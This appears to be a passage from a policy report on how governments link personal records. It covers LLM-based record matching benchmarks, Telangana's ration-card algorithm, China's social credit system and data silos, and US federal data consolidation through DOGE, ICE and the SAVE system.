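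In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) compared the two approaches on several tasks. One was to search one million records for North Carolina voters who had changed address, using only their names and year of birth. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of links that are correct with the share of true matches found.

| Task | Best older method | Best method using language models |
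|---|---|---|
| Voters who changed address | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Names in six languages, matched to English | 35.0 | 75.9 |
| Handwritten census occupations, matched to official titles | 35.7 | 65.9 |
| Summaries of bills, matched to the bills | 1.2 | 95.5 |

Language models barely improved on methods from the 1960s for matching ordinary government records on people, but they helped with text that conventional software could hardly use. In a separate simulation, the older methods handled spelling errors, nicknames and missing values well, but failed when someone had swapped the first and last names or typed the full name into one field.

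Dasanaike also removed the true record for one voter in five. Splink then linked 8.8% of these voters to someone else, compared with 6.5% for EnsembleLink (Dasanaike's own method), 1.8% for another Fellegi–Sunter program, and 1.0% for a method that uses GPT-5.2 to label examples. The last two figures come from only a handful of errors among 400 voters. Still, the results suggest that a more modern method is not necessarily safer for people who should have no match.

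Language models have done better on sanctions lists, where records are messier. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, over a third of them pairs of people. The existing rule-based software scored 91.3, and GPT-4o scored 99.0. One pair was two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The rules gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although they had different fathers and identity numbers.

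Overall, the rules wrongly accepted about 60% of non-matching pairs, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair because OpenSanctions, the organisation that compiles the lists, had set its rules to catch every possible match and let analysts discard the mistakes. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a third of the pairs followed automatically from earlier matches and a program that called every pair a match would have scored 87.

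Matching does not seem to need the most powerful models. A model small enough for an agency to run on its own machines scored 98.2 on the sanctions data. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine datasets of products, books, films and publications. Their smallest generative model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 84.4 after training on at most a few thousand examples per dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini averaged 82.0 without such training. Larger models sometimes did worse, and on one dataset one type of matcher's score fell from 97.6 to 85.0 as the model grew. None of the nine datasets were about people, but if the results also hold for personal records, restricting frontier AI models would do little to limit record linkage.

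Computation is not much of a limit either, provided the language model is given only the most likely candidates. One of the local models that Smith and colleagues tested took about 25 seconds per pair, which is far too slow to compare a million people with 300 million records (3×10¹⁴ pairs). EnsembleLink first uses faster methods to find at most 60 candidates for each person. It links 1,000 people to a million records in about ten minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Even if the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, 1,000 GPUs could link a million people to 300 million records in about two days.

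Commercial models are also cheap. The method that uses GPT-5.2 cost about $2 for some 3,000 voters, less than a tenth of a cent each, because GPT-5.2 labels only a sample of pairs and a simpler program does the rest. In *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2025) put up to nine records into each request instead of two, which cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 22 with similar or better accuracy.

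### Which obstacles remain

The largest savings may come from the work that precedes matching. In Steiner and Bizer's experiment, GPT-5.2 identified what columns contained even when they had only labels such as "Attribute_1" and "Attribute_2". Conventional software that compares column labels scored an average of 32 on the same task. Matching programs trained on examples labelled by GPT-5.2 scored 93.7, slightly above the 91.6 for those trained on the students' examples. But the experiment used flat tables, and a tax office may spread one person's records over dozens of linked tables.

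Models can also sometimes infer information that a record lacks. Dasanaike asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to infer the religious sect of Lebanese voters from their names and places of residence. It was right for 66.5% of voters from the seven largest sects, including 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, but only 34% of Greek Catholics. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had to order people to register their descent, whereas a government that wanted to find a minority with distinctive names today might need only a voter roll and a language model.

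A model cannot work out an unrecorded address from a name, or match records that an agency refuses to hand over. Better matching also does not correct false records. In the northern Indian state of Haryana, a family database wrongly listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists. They would have lost their pensions even if software had matched every one of them to the right entry, because the entries themselves were wrong.

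### Samagra Vedika

Officials in Telangana have acted on this kind of matching through a system called Samagra Vedika, which the state offered to the central government under the name Samagram. The main account of the consequences is the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The company Posidex built the system in 2016 to help the Hyderabad police profile people of interest. The state began using it for food rations that year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

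The system uses databases that include vehicle, property, electricity connection and pension records. Amnesty International (2024) reports that the state had more than 380 million records available. Judging by a presentation that officials gave to the World Bank, the software compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. When someone applies for subsidised food, it looks for a close enough match with a record that would make the family ineligible, such as one showing car ownership. Officials may overrule the result, but must give reasons and evidence.

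Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her family's ration card in 2016 because the software had matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Bee found the car's real owner and took the evidence to the officials. They admitted the mistake but still refused the card, this time saying the family's income was too high, which was also false.

Nobody knows how many such cases there were. According to the Pulitzer Center, Telangana cancelled 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. The software came into use only in 2016, so it cannot have caused all of these cancellations. Deccan Chronicle later cited records showing only 411,306 cancellations since the state's creation in 2014, and it is unclear why the two counts differ so much.

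In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards through field visits, Deccan Herald reported. By July the state had received 491,899 applications for review and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The software's error rate across all cancelled cards could be lower or higher than this. It could be lower because people who had lost their cards wrongly were probably more likely to apply. It could be higher because some of them may never have heard of the review, and because officials often sided with the software. The state had said that vehicles or houses were attributed to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

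An independent test could have settled the matter, but the state refused to release the code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty International then spent a year planning to test Posidex's general matching software with invented records, but could not afford to buy access. Amnesty argues that the state has an incentive to set a low threshold, because the system has to find enough fraud to justify its cost.

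The state kept using the software to screen applications for new ration cards, according to South First. One official defended it by saying Al Jazeera, which first published the investigation, had highlighted only a single wrongful exclusion. Even a low error rate would affect many families in a scheme this large. In August 2026 Telangana launched new cards for 10.5 million families, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026). If 1% of them lost their cards because of a false match, that would be 105,000 families.

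### Errors and a government that tolerates them

A government that does not mind harming the wrong people can lower the threshold for a match, so that it misses fewer of the people it wants but makes more false links. It can also do without most of the clerks, as Telangana in effect did when it cancelled cards and left families to prove the mistake afterwards.

False links restrain even a ruthless government when it has to send someone, but hardly at all when it can act by changing a record. In the example of the man who moved house, the government could act against him and all 12 of his namesakes. Stopping 13 payments instead of one takes no extra work and saves money, but visiting 13 homes takes 13 times as much work as visiting one. If 97% of the officers' leads were wrong, as in the search where few people have a true match, the 600 visits a year in the toy model would reach only about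 20 of the people the government wanted.

They also make threats less effective. If punishment falls mostly on people who did nothing, obeying gives little protection. People might become more cautious in general, but they would have less reason to avoid the particular conduct the government wants to stop.

Courts can also impose consequences for errors, but three months after the Supreme Court's order, Telangana had restored only 15,471 ration cards, and it kept using the software.

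Missed links are a problem even for a ruthless government, because they let people it is looking for escape. Lowering the match threshold recovers only some of these links, and the German results suggest that adding one more identifying column would often help more than using a better model.

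## China's social credit system and agencies that withhold data

China gives every citizen an identity number, so officials can usually tell whether two files describe the same person. A more common problem is that they cannot get one of the files because the agency that holds it does not want to share it. The best-documented example of this is the social credit system, a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local points schemes that officials use to track whether people and companies obey the law.

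### Blacklists, codes and pilots

China's social credit system began in the early 2000s as an attempt to make lending safer. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to extend it to business, government, the courts and society at large by 2020. Neither this plan nor the later national policies defined "credit", according to *From Datafication to Data State*. By 2021, 47 institutions had helped shape the system, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS.

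The social credit system relies mostly on blacklists for enforcement. The best-known is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have failed to comply with court judgments, mostly by not paying. In 2016 the court agreed with 43 other bodies, including ministries, party agencies and the national railway company, to punish these people jointly. Someone on the list can lose the right to fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send a child to an expensive private school. By the end of 2018 the list had blocked 17 million purchases of air tickets and 5.4 million of high-speed rail tickets, according to South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*. Blocking these purchases requires neither AI nor much data integration, since a ticket seller only has to check one identity number against one list.

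Companies were harder to track, because an offender could start again in another place or under another regulator. A scheme launched in 2015 therefore gave every company and organisation a single code. Agencies attach their records to these codes and to citizens' identity numbers, then send the records to a national credit information platform. The platform also passes records back to the provinces. Jiangsu, a rich eastern province, had sent the platform 3.5 billion records by the end of 2020 and received 191 million in return, according to *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025).

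Cities also ran pilots, and 28 of them became official models in 2018 and 2019. Some pilots went beyond blacklists and gave residents points for everyday behaviour.

### How points worked in Rongcheng

Rongcheng, a coastal city with about 740,000 adult residents, ran the most famous of these schemes. Every adult started with 1,000 points, and more than 200 rules could raise or lower the total. People gained points for donating blood, volunteering or reporting counterfeit goods. They lost five points for a traffic ticket, and also lost points for evading tax or breaking family planning rules.

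The total determined a grade from AAA to D. Residents with the top grade got free medical check-ups, 30 cubic metres of free water a year, 300 yuan (about $45) off their heating bills and easier loans. Those with a D lost access to government subsidies, jobs and contracts.

Collecting the data was slow work. In one village, Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers", walked around every day with pen and paper. A man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop got two points, and one who donated a television for the meeting room got 30. Yang added up the scores each month on an old calculator, and told the South China Morning Post that the job left no time for farming. Nobody in Yang's part of the village lost a point in the first year. In the city itself, few people on the street had heard of their score.

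The scheme was harsher on people who complained about officials. In 2018 Rongcheng added rules for petitioners, who appeal to higher authorities when their local government has failed them. Petitioning in a "sensitive area" of Beijing led to an automatic D. Another rule deducted 10 points each time someone repeatedly complained online "in spite". A man named Gao had sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's two-decade medical dispute, and officials counted 95 such complaints in three weeks. He lost 950 points, a ​penalty that could have been calculated by hand, and fell to a D.

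The rules also weighed heavily on state employees. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city of one million that they call Meritown. The city's 389 rules included penalties for government staff who played cards at work or were rude to clients. Public servants had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion. In Rongcheng, a senior hospital employee said the points had made her drive more carefully. Because an employer can enforce a score through hiring and promotion, without police, these schemes probably gave city leaders more control over their own staff than over taxi drivers and shopkeepers.

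From 2021, Rongcheng residents had to apply to take part in the city's social credit scheme, which could only give rewards, according to Brussee's *China's social credit score*. The central government had already told cities in 2019 not to penalise citizens on the basis of scores.

### The belief in a single score

China does not give each citizen a single score based on AI monitoring of cameras and internet records, and the 2014 plan did not include one. Many people outside China think such a score exists, partly because of Sesame Credit, a commercial rating run by the technology company Alibaba. Some cities do have scores, but people mostly ignore them. About 15% of residents had activated an account in Hangzhou, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu. Each city uses its own criteria and does not share its scores with the others.

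MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring systems. Officials in the model cities often relied on Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat, and some published their blacklists as images, which other agencies' software cannot easily read. Just over 700,000 people and companies were on the blacklists, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for unpaid court judgments.

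The official totals make the system look much larger. Many model cities claimed to hold over a billion pieces of information each, but MERICS estimated that even they produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. Jiangsu had 5.6 billion data points on about 64 million people in 2020, or about 88 per person. If MERICS's estimate also held there, at most one or two of those 88 would be real credit data.

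*From Datafication to Data State* is more alarming. It accepts that the system is fragmented but concludes that the government appeared to have met its targets for institutions and infrastructure by the end of 2020. Both descriptions can be true because the platforms existed and agencies had connected to them, as the targets required, but the databases were often incomplete or full of irrelevant records.

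### Why agencies withhold data

The most detailed evidence on withheld data comes from a model city on China's east coast, which Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021) call City Z in *Hobbling Big Brother*. They base their account on interviews with 23 people there, six of them officials working on social credit. By November 2020, 667 government units had uploaded 1.26 billion items to the city's sharing platform, but some of the most useful records were still missing.

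The courts, the tax office, customs and the central bank's local branch answer to their own superiors in the province or in Beijing, so the mayor cannot order them to release data. If they refuse, the city has to negotiate with their superiors and then file a request. The police do answer to the city, but they also withheld data. City statisticians working on the census found nothing from the police on the platform. In such cases the city's leaders have to step in.

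The office in charge of social credit had neither the authority nor the staff to force agencies to share data. Money was short even in Jiangsu, whose system other provinces treat as a model. Jiangsu spent 10 million yuan a year on social credit between 2009 and 2013, about 0.002% of the provincial budget, though it later received special grants as well. Knight reports that the province's steering group of senior officials was supposed to meet every six months but met only three times between 2015 and 2020.

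Officials also worry about blame. In 2010, Suining County in Jiangsu started scoring its residents and printed their names, addresses and points on the front page of the local newspaper. The national press condemned the scheme, and some critics compared it to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war. Ten years later, the city of Suzhou withdrew a new scoring app three days after its launch. Having learned from such cases, officials in City Z put most of their effort into rating businesses, which they had done for years, and kept residents' scores secret.

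Fear of blame explains the reluctance to score people better than it explains the reluctance to share files. Brussee, in *China's digital paradox*, offers a more convincing reason for withholding files. Local governments have long used information that Beijing lacks as an advantage in dealing with it. If Beijing can open the original records, it no longer depends on local governments' reports and can start to monitor local officials too. Keeping records separate can therefore protect officials from their own leaders, even in a state where it does little to protect citizens. Joining the records would concentrate power within the Chinese state.

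Even when agencies are willing to share data, some is lost because their formats are incompatible. Cities and ministries use different definitions, rating scales and blacklists. Only 10% to 25% of the entries on various industry blacklists reached the central databases, and even the best-standardised databases were no more than 90% complete. If two regulators each pass on 25% of their entries and the gaps are unrelated, the central database will show both offences for only about 6% of the people or companies on both lists.

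Finally, local officials have reasons to falsify the data they do share, because their superiors judge them by numbers. In City Z, every resident started with 550 points and needed 650 for a "good" rating, yet 6.89 million of the 6.91 million adults with scores were rated "good". Officials must have given nearly everyone at least 100 extra points. Tsai and colleagues suspect that officials rigged the scores to satisfy their superiors without provoking the public. A program that rated every resident "good" would match the city's data 99.7% of the time, so even an excellent model could learn very little from these scores.

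### Campaigns against "data islands"

Chinese officials call data silos "data islands", and the central government has been trying to get rid of them since the 1990s. In 2015 it issued a national plan for big data, and cities began setting up big-data bureaus to collect records from every department. By October 2018, 79 cities had one. A 2021 law required a standardised system for sharing data, and work on a unified national system began in 2022, according to Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025). The repeated campaigns suggest that earlier ones left much of the problem unsolved.

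*The big data bureau* (Tsai, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes how the bureaus worked in four cities. Departments upload their records to a main platform. A department that needs records for a particular task, such as running a loan scheme, asks to copy them to its own smaller platform and must send back any new data it collects. Before these bureaus existed, the environmental office could fine a company while the market regulator rated it excellent.

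The same three authors wrote the City Z study, but they are more positive here and conclude that the bureaus solve the problem "to a certain extent". Both accounts can be right if departments cooperate on a specific task that the mayor supports but withhold data when merely told to upload everything.

The bureaus also change who can refuse a request for data. A department needs the approval of the city's leaders to download data, and the agency that collected the records apparently has no veto once it has uploaded them. This may be why the police in City Z preferred not to upload their records.

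### Health codes

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly Chinese agencies could combine data when their leaders insisted. In early 2020 Hangzhou's police and health commission built a health code, a coloured QR code on people's phones. It combined symptoms that people reported in an app with identity numbers, phone numbers, addresses and workplaces from the city's big-data bureau, and data on where people had been from the three main telecom companies. A green code let its holder enter public places, while yellow meant seven days of quarantine at home and red meant fourteen.

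By mid-February 2020 the health codes covered all of Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, and by August the authorities were promoting them across the country. The rollout was disorganized at first because regions set their own standards. Even so, officials got agencies to share data within months, which years of social credit campaigns had failed to achieve.

The task was also much simpler. A health code needed a person's identity, recent locations and symptoms to produce one of three colours, so nobody had to agree on what "trustworthy" means. The codes were also easy to enforce, since anyone guarding the door of a shop or station could check a phone. Cities also used their social credit platforms during the pandemic to reward doctors who volunteered in Hubei and punish people who "spread rumours" online.

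In 2022 officials in Henan province used health codes against protesters. Four rural banks had frozen their customers' savings in April, and in June depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Many found that their codes had turned red. The city's discipline inspectors later announced that officials had assigned red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were elsewhere and had only scanned a Zhengzhou location code that someone had sent them. The city punished five officials.

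To do this, officials needed only a list of the banks' customers and the power to change one field in a database, similar to the J on Dutch registration cards. The red codes delayed the protest but did not prevent it. Hundreds of depositors gathered in Zhengzhou in July, and security men, many of them in plain clothes, broke up the crowd by force. The state still needed enforcement capacity to deal with people determined to turn up.

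### Can bad data mislead an autocrat's AI?

Falsified scores are one example of the distorted data that can mislead autocrats. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could leave autocrats worse informed. People are afraid to tell autocrats what they think, and AI models used to fill the gap learn from data that fear and censorship have already distorted. The ruler then acts on false results that look scientific, and these actions produce more distorted data. In a democracy, elections and a free press have some chance of breaking this loop.

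Eddie Yang tested part of this idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. Models were less accurate at identifying posts to censor when more censorship and repression had come before. If most people who are angry at the mayor hide it, their posts look just like those of people who are content. The drop in accuracy was larger during crises, when people say what they really think. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

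That last result weakens the argument, because developers in China can train language models on text from all over the world. Yang also studied speech, which people can censor themselves, whereas they have much less control over records of their wages, journeys and phone locations. AI may give an autocrat a badly wrong estimate of how many citizens are secretly disloyal, but the autocrat can still find a particular debtor or petitioner without knowing anyone's opinions.

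Integration can also expose falsification. An official who inflates a factory's output would have to make its tax and electricity records match the false figure. Yu and Creemers, in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, report that the central government hopes automation will reduce local officials' discretion, and with it corruption. Comparing records exposes falsification only if the sources are independent, because a city office that writes all of the records can make them agree.

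The Chinese government has meanwhile made political filtering part of its technical standards. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that, under rules from August 2025, a high-quality dataset for training AI must have a "correct" viewpoint and contain nothing that violates "socialist core values". A model trained only on such data might well be poor at recognising discontent, but the filtering does not alter the tax files that officials later use the model to analyse.

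The argument from bad data seems strong for AI that advises rulers on what the public wants, and fairly weak for AI that helps officials find people. It also offers citizens little comfort, since a misinformed ruler can still do them great harm.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

On 31 March 2025 the party leadership and China's State Council published 23 measures to improve the social credit system. The measures set uniform rules for every type of person and organisation the system covers, but still did not include a universal score (Table.Media, *Social Credit System*, 2025). Most of the consequences fall on companies. Those that the authorities class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings (Interesse, *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*). New rules on how companies can get negative records removed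 took effect in April 2026 (CMS, *Corporate Reputation in China*). That month the government also announced common rules for rating companies, partly to help small firms borrow (Xinhua, *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation*, 2026).

Separate regulations, in force since August 2025, directly address agencies that withhold data. Departments may not collect data that they can get from another department, and they must connect their platforms to one national system, according to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025). They may not invent their own conditions for sharing, and they need a legal justification to refuse a request, as the research firm China Policy notes. In the toy model, these rules are meant to raise P, the share of records that agencies let one another use.

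The regulations do not cover state secrets or "work secrets", as Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) points out. This leaves at least one large gap, since an agency that wants to withhold a file could presumably try to classify it as one or the other. The police are probably best placed to do this.

The National Data Administration, a central agency founded in 2023, is also building up data for AI. In June 2026 it issued a plan for datasets in 19 sectors, including public security and social credit. A national platform, in trial use since April, lets officials monitor these datasets and users search for them. The plan describes the intended design as "physically distributed but logically centralized". Records stay where they are, but shared catalogues and rules make them usable as if they were in one place, which is close to a hub. The government used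 the same phrase in its 2015 big-data plan.

Hoffman expects the datasets to make both social credit and policing more effective. That may be right in the long run, but data for training a model differ from data for looking someone up. A hospital could supply a million scans to train a diagnostic model without letting police open any patient's file. The plan could therefore improve China's models a good deal without linking many personal records.

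The police can also get data through the Data Security Law of 2021, which requires organisations that hold data to hand them to the police and state security on demand. The police in City Z, however, would not share their own data even for a census. Fragmentation seems to hinder civilian agencies more than it hinders the police.

### Inability or low priority?

China's leaders may have failed to join the records, or they may not have tried very hard. Brussee leans towards the second explanation for citizen scores. Most people in China behave as the government wishes, and it already has covert tools for suppressing dissidents, so scoring everybody would be an inefficient way to find a few. The small budgets fit this view, as does the central government's ban on penalties based on scores, which it would probably not have imposed if it had wanted to use scores to control people.

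Jiangsu provides a further test because its data did grow. Its records on individuals increased 56-fold between 2015 and 2020, though padding probably accounts for some of the growth. Officials used the system to check 232,500 businesses, and banks requested 94 million pieces of information for lending decisions. The province's list of uses also includes background checks on 828 candidates for civil service jobs, but no general scoring or monitoring of residents. Jiangsu had identity numbers, a working platform and files on 64 million people, but did not use them for mass control. Since it had the data, the most likely constraint was the limits Beijing had set on the system's purpose.

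Low priority does not fully explain these problems. Beijing clearly wanted agencies to share their blacklists, since its policy was that people and companies proven untrustworthy in one place should face restrictions everywhere. Yet most entries on many industry lists never reached the central databases. MERICS found that police systems have also suffered from inconsistent standards between regions, even though they matter more to the government and have advanced faster. These systems include the police platform in Xinjiang.

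So China lacks a citizen score mainly by choice, but its shared databases have gaps because it cannot make agencies cooperate. Brussee helps explain the difference by arguing that officials adopt a system quickly when the leadership sees a threat to stability, when the system tracks only a few things, and when few regions and departments have to agree. Health codes met the first two conditions, and social credit met none.

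If this is right, the Chinese state's P depends on the purpose. It can be low for routine purposes and rise within weeks for a narrow one that the leadership considers urgent. The silos persist because the leadership cannot treat every purpose as an emergency.

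## Legal limits on combining government records

China's leadership has to push agencies to share data, whereas the US Congress has tried to keep federal agencies from sharing too much. Its laws rest on purpose limitation, the rule that officials may not freely use data collected for one purpose for another. The United States is a good test of how far such rules restrain a government, because the other obstacles to combining federal records were small when the Trump administration began doing so in 2025. Nearly all citizens already had a Social Security number, which many agencies used as an identifier, and ordinary database software could join the records.

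### The Privacy Act of 1974

In the 1960s, reformers proposed a National Data Center that would combine records from various agencies and probably identify people by their Social Security numbers. The proposal caused a public outcry, Congress held hearings on computers and privacy, and the plan was abandoned, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). If Clarke was right that the technology did not yet exist, the project would have failed even if Congress had not stopped it.

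The hearings led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies from disclosing a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's consent. The most important of the law's several exceptions is for a "routine use", meaning a use "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected".

An agency can add routine uses itself. If the Social Security Administration wants to send people's addresses to a housing agency, it has to inform Congress and publish a notice describing the records, the people they cover and the new use, then allow 30 days for comments. No judge or outside regulator has to approve the plan. A court considers whether the new use is compatible with the old one only if somebody sues.

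In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, in which agencies compare whole databases to find people who appear in both. The agencies must first sign a written agreement. For benefit programs, they must also check a match independently and notify the person before cutting a payment, a step Telangana skipped with its ration cards. The law also says that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" linking people's records across agencies. This is weaker than a ban, since another law could still authorise one.

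Tax records have stronger protection. After President Nixon's White House sought tax information on its opponents, Congress made all tax returns confidential in 1976 and listed the exceptions in the statute. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore cannot create a new exception by publishing a notice. An official who leaks a return can go to prison for up to five years.

### The order on information silos

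On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which directed agency heads to eliminate "information silos". They were to give designated officials full access to all unclassified records and obtain data from state programs that receive federal money. The order applied only as far as existing law allowed, but it shifted the burden of justification to officials who withheld records, because they were now defying the president. China's data-sharing regulations of the same year also shifted this burden toward officials who withheld data.

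The administration defended combining records mainly as a way to fight fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had estimated in 2024 that fraud cost the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Officials can detect some of this fraud by comparing two lists. After Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths, the Treasury reported that it had prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in five months. The benefit was real but tiny compared with the estimated losses, and it came from a narrow exchange that Congress had approved.

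*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes three waves of data-sharing since 2025. First, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team initially led by Elon Musk, got access to agency systems. Agencies then shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and finally the administration tried to use federal data to purge state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo, who work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, consider all three unlawful. They argue that combining data leads to mistakes and abuse, and may discourage people from paying taxes, claiming benefits or voting.

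### Officials who refused

Several senior officials resisted DOGE. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left in January 2025 after a dispute over access to the system that makes most federal payments. Michelle King, the acting head of SSA, left in February after a similar dispute. The administration replaced her with Leland Dudek, a lower-ranking official who had already been helping DOGE. Also in February, 21 technologists resigned together from the office that had become DOGE, saying they would not help put Americans' sensitive data at risk.

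Charles Borges, SSA's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint in August and resigned a few days later. The complaint alleged that DOGE staff had copied the master file of Social Security numbers to a cloud server without independent security checks. The agency replied that the data were secure.

Replacing people took days, and the resignations did more to inform the public than to protect the data.

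In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland restricted DOGE's access to personal records at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction about eleven weeks later, on 6 June.

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, agreed that the IRS would help ICE find immigrants who had deportation orders or were under criminal investigation. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, decided to leave after the agreement became public.

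The agencies relied on an exception for criminal investigations, which requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's name and address, so it is poorly suited to finding people who have moved. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS returned about 47,000 addresses, less than 4% of the number requested.

In November a federal judge in Washington halted further transfers, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. In February 2026 an appeals court in a related case declined to block the agreement, so the exception may be wider than that judge thought. Still, the tax statute seems to have restrained the government more than the Privacy Act did, even though the IRS already had the data and finding an address is simple.

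### Palantir and ELITE

Much of the software for working with combined federal data comes from Palantir, a company that builds data platforms for armies, police forces and businesses. In spring 2025 ICE gave it a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help select and track people for deportation. The *New York Times* reported in May that the company's growing federal work could make it easy to merge information from different agencies. Palantir then denied that it was building a master database and said its customers control their own data and decide who can see it.

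The denial may well be accurate, but it mainly concerns where the data are stored. That matters little to an ICE officer who can search several agencies' records through one screen.

Palantir's products for ICE include an app called Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE). Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ELITE combines data from government agencies and other sources into dossiers on possible targets, puts these people on lists and maps their locations. It also gives each target a "confidence score" for how accurate the information is. The score addresses a problem of enforcement capacity, since officers waste trips when they go to old addresses.

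ELITE reached officers' phones during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26. ICE had just added more than 12,000 employees in a rushed hiring campaign. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on deportation officers' phones, and one hired in that campaign said new officers could use it before passing a full background check. The government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for such a system. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse.

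The timing makes the app's effect hard to judge. If arrests rose, the cause could have been the data, Palantir's software or the thousands of extra officers. The lack of a privacy assessment suggests that a rule requiring an agency to publish its plans does little if the agency ignores it and nobody goes to court in time.

### How SAVE became a citizenship database

The best-documented case of federal integration is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), an online service run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It grew out of a 1986 law that required a system for checking immigrants' status, and states have also used it to check voters since 2005. An executive order on elections, issued on 25 March 2025, required DHS to give states free access to suitable systems for checking voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to make its databases available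 for the same purpose. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched an expanded SAVE a week later.

| | Before May 2025 | After the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mostly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Also citizens by birth |
| Number needed for a search | A DHS number, such as an alien registration number | A full or partial Social Security number is enough |
| Size of a search | One person | A whole list |
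| Main records | DHS and some State and Justice Department records | Also SSA's master file |

To check voters, an election office uploads a spreadsheet of their names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to SAVE, which passes the data to the Social Security Administration (SSA). SSA's system reports whether each number, name and date of birth matches its master file, and adds codes for citizenship and death. If the file shows that a voter is a living citizen, the search ends there.

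If the first check does not confirm a voter's citizenship and a DHS number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems, and an analyst then reviews any case that is still unclear. Without a DHS number, SAVE usually prompts the election office to supply one. Most voters' files don't include this number, so the office may have to ask the voter for proof of citizenship instead.

The project took 58 days from the president's order to the launch, so the agencies evidently already had the technology to join these records. The change was in their permission to do so, which is P in the toy model.

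The government used the system far more often to check benefits than to check voters. By July 2026, federal agencies had submitted over 298 million requests, most of them using the new features, according to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*. Election officials had used the system to confirm the citizenship of more than 65 million voters in 26 states.

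### Errors in the voter checks

SSA's master file is not a reliable record of citizenship. People who naturalise need not tell SSA until they want a new card or claim a benefit. A woman who got her number as a foreign student and became a citizen ten years later may still be coded as a foreign student. The citizenship field is blank in some older records.

DHS's internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 warned that shortfalls in SSA's data could produce incomplete or false results, and described the expanded system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

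SAVE flagged 28,635 voters as possible non-citizens, or about one for every 2,300 it confirmed as citizens. Officials in Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 flagged voters and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). If the same range held everywhere, about 2,900 to 6,000 flagged voters would be citizens. Nobody has shown that it does. Travis County may have an unusual share of naturalised citizens, and other counties may have investigated less carefully.

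The error rate can be 21% among flagged voters and still be very low overall, since six thousand people are less than 0.01% of those checked. But the mistakes fall mostly on naturalised citizens, and they are much more common among the people officials might act against.

SAVE can find the right person's record and still return the wrong answer because the record is out of date. Better matching would not prevent these mistakes, just as it would not have prevented living people from being listed as dead in Haryana.

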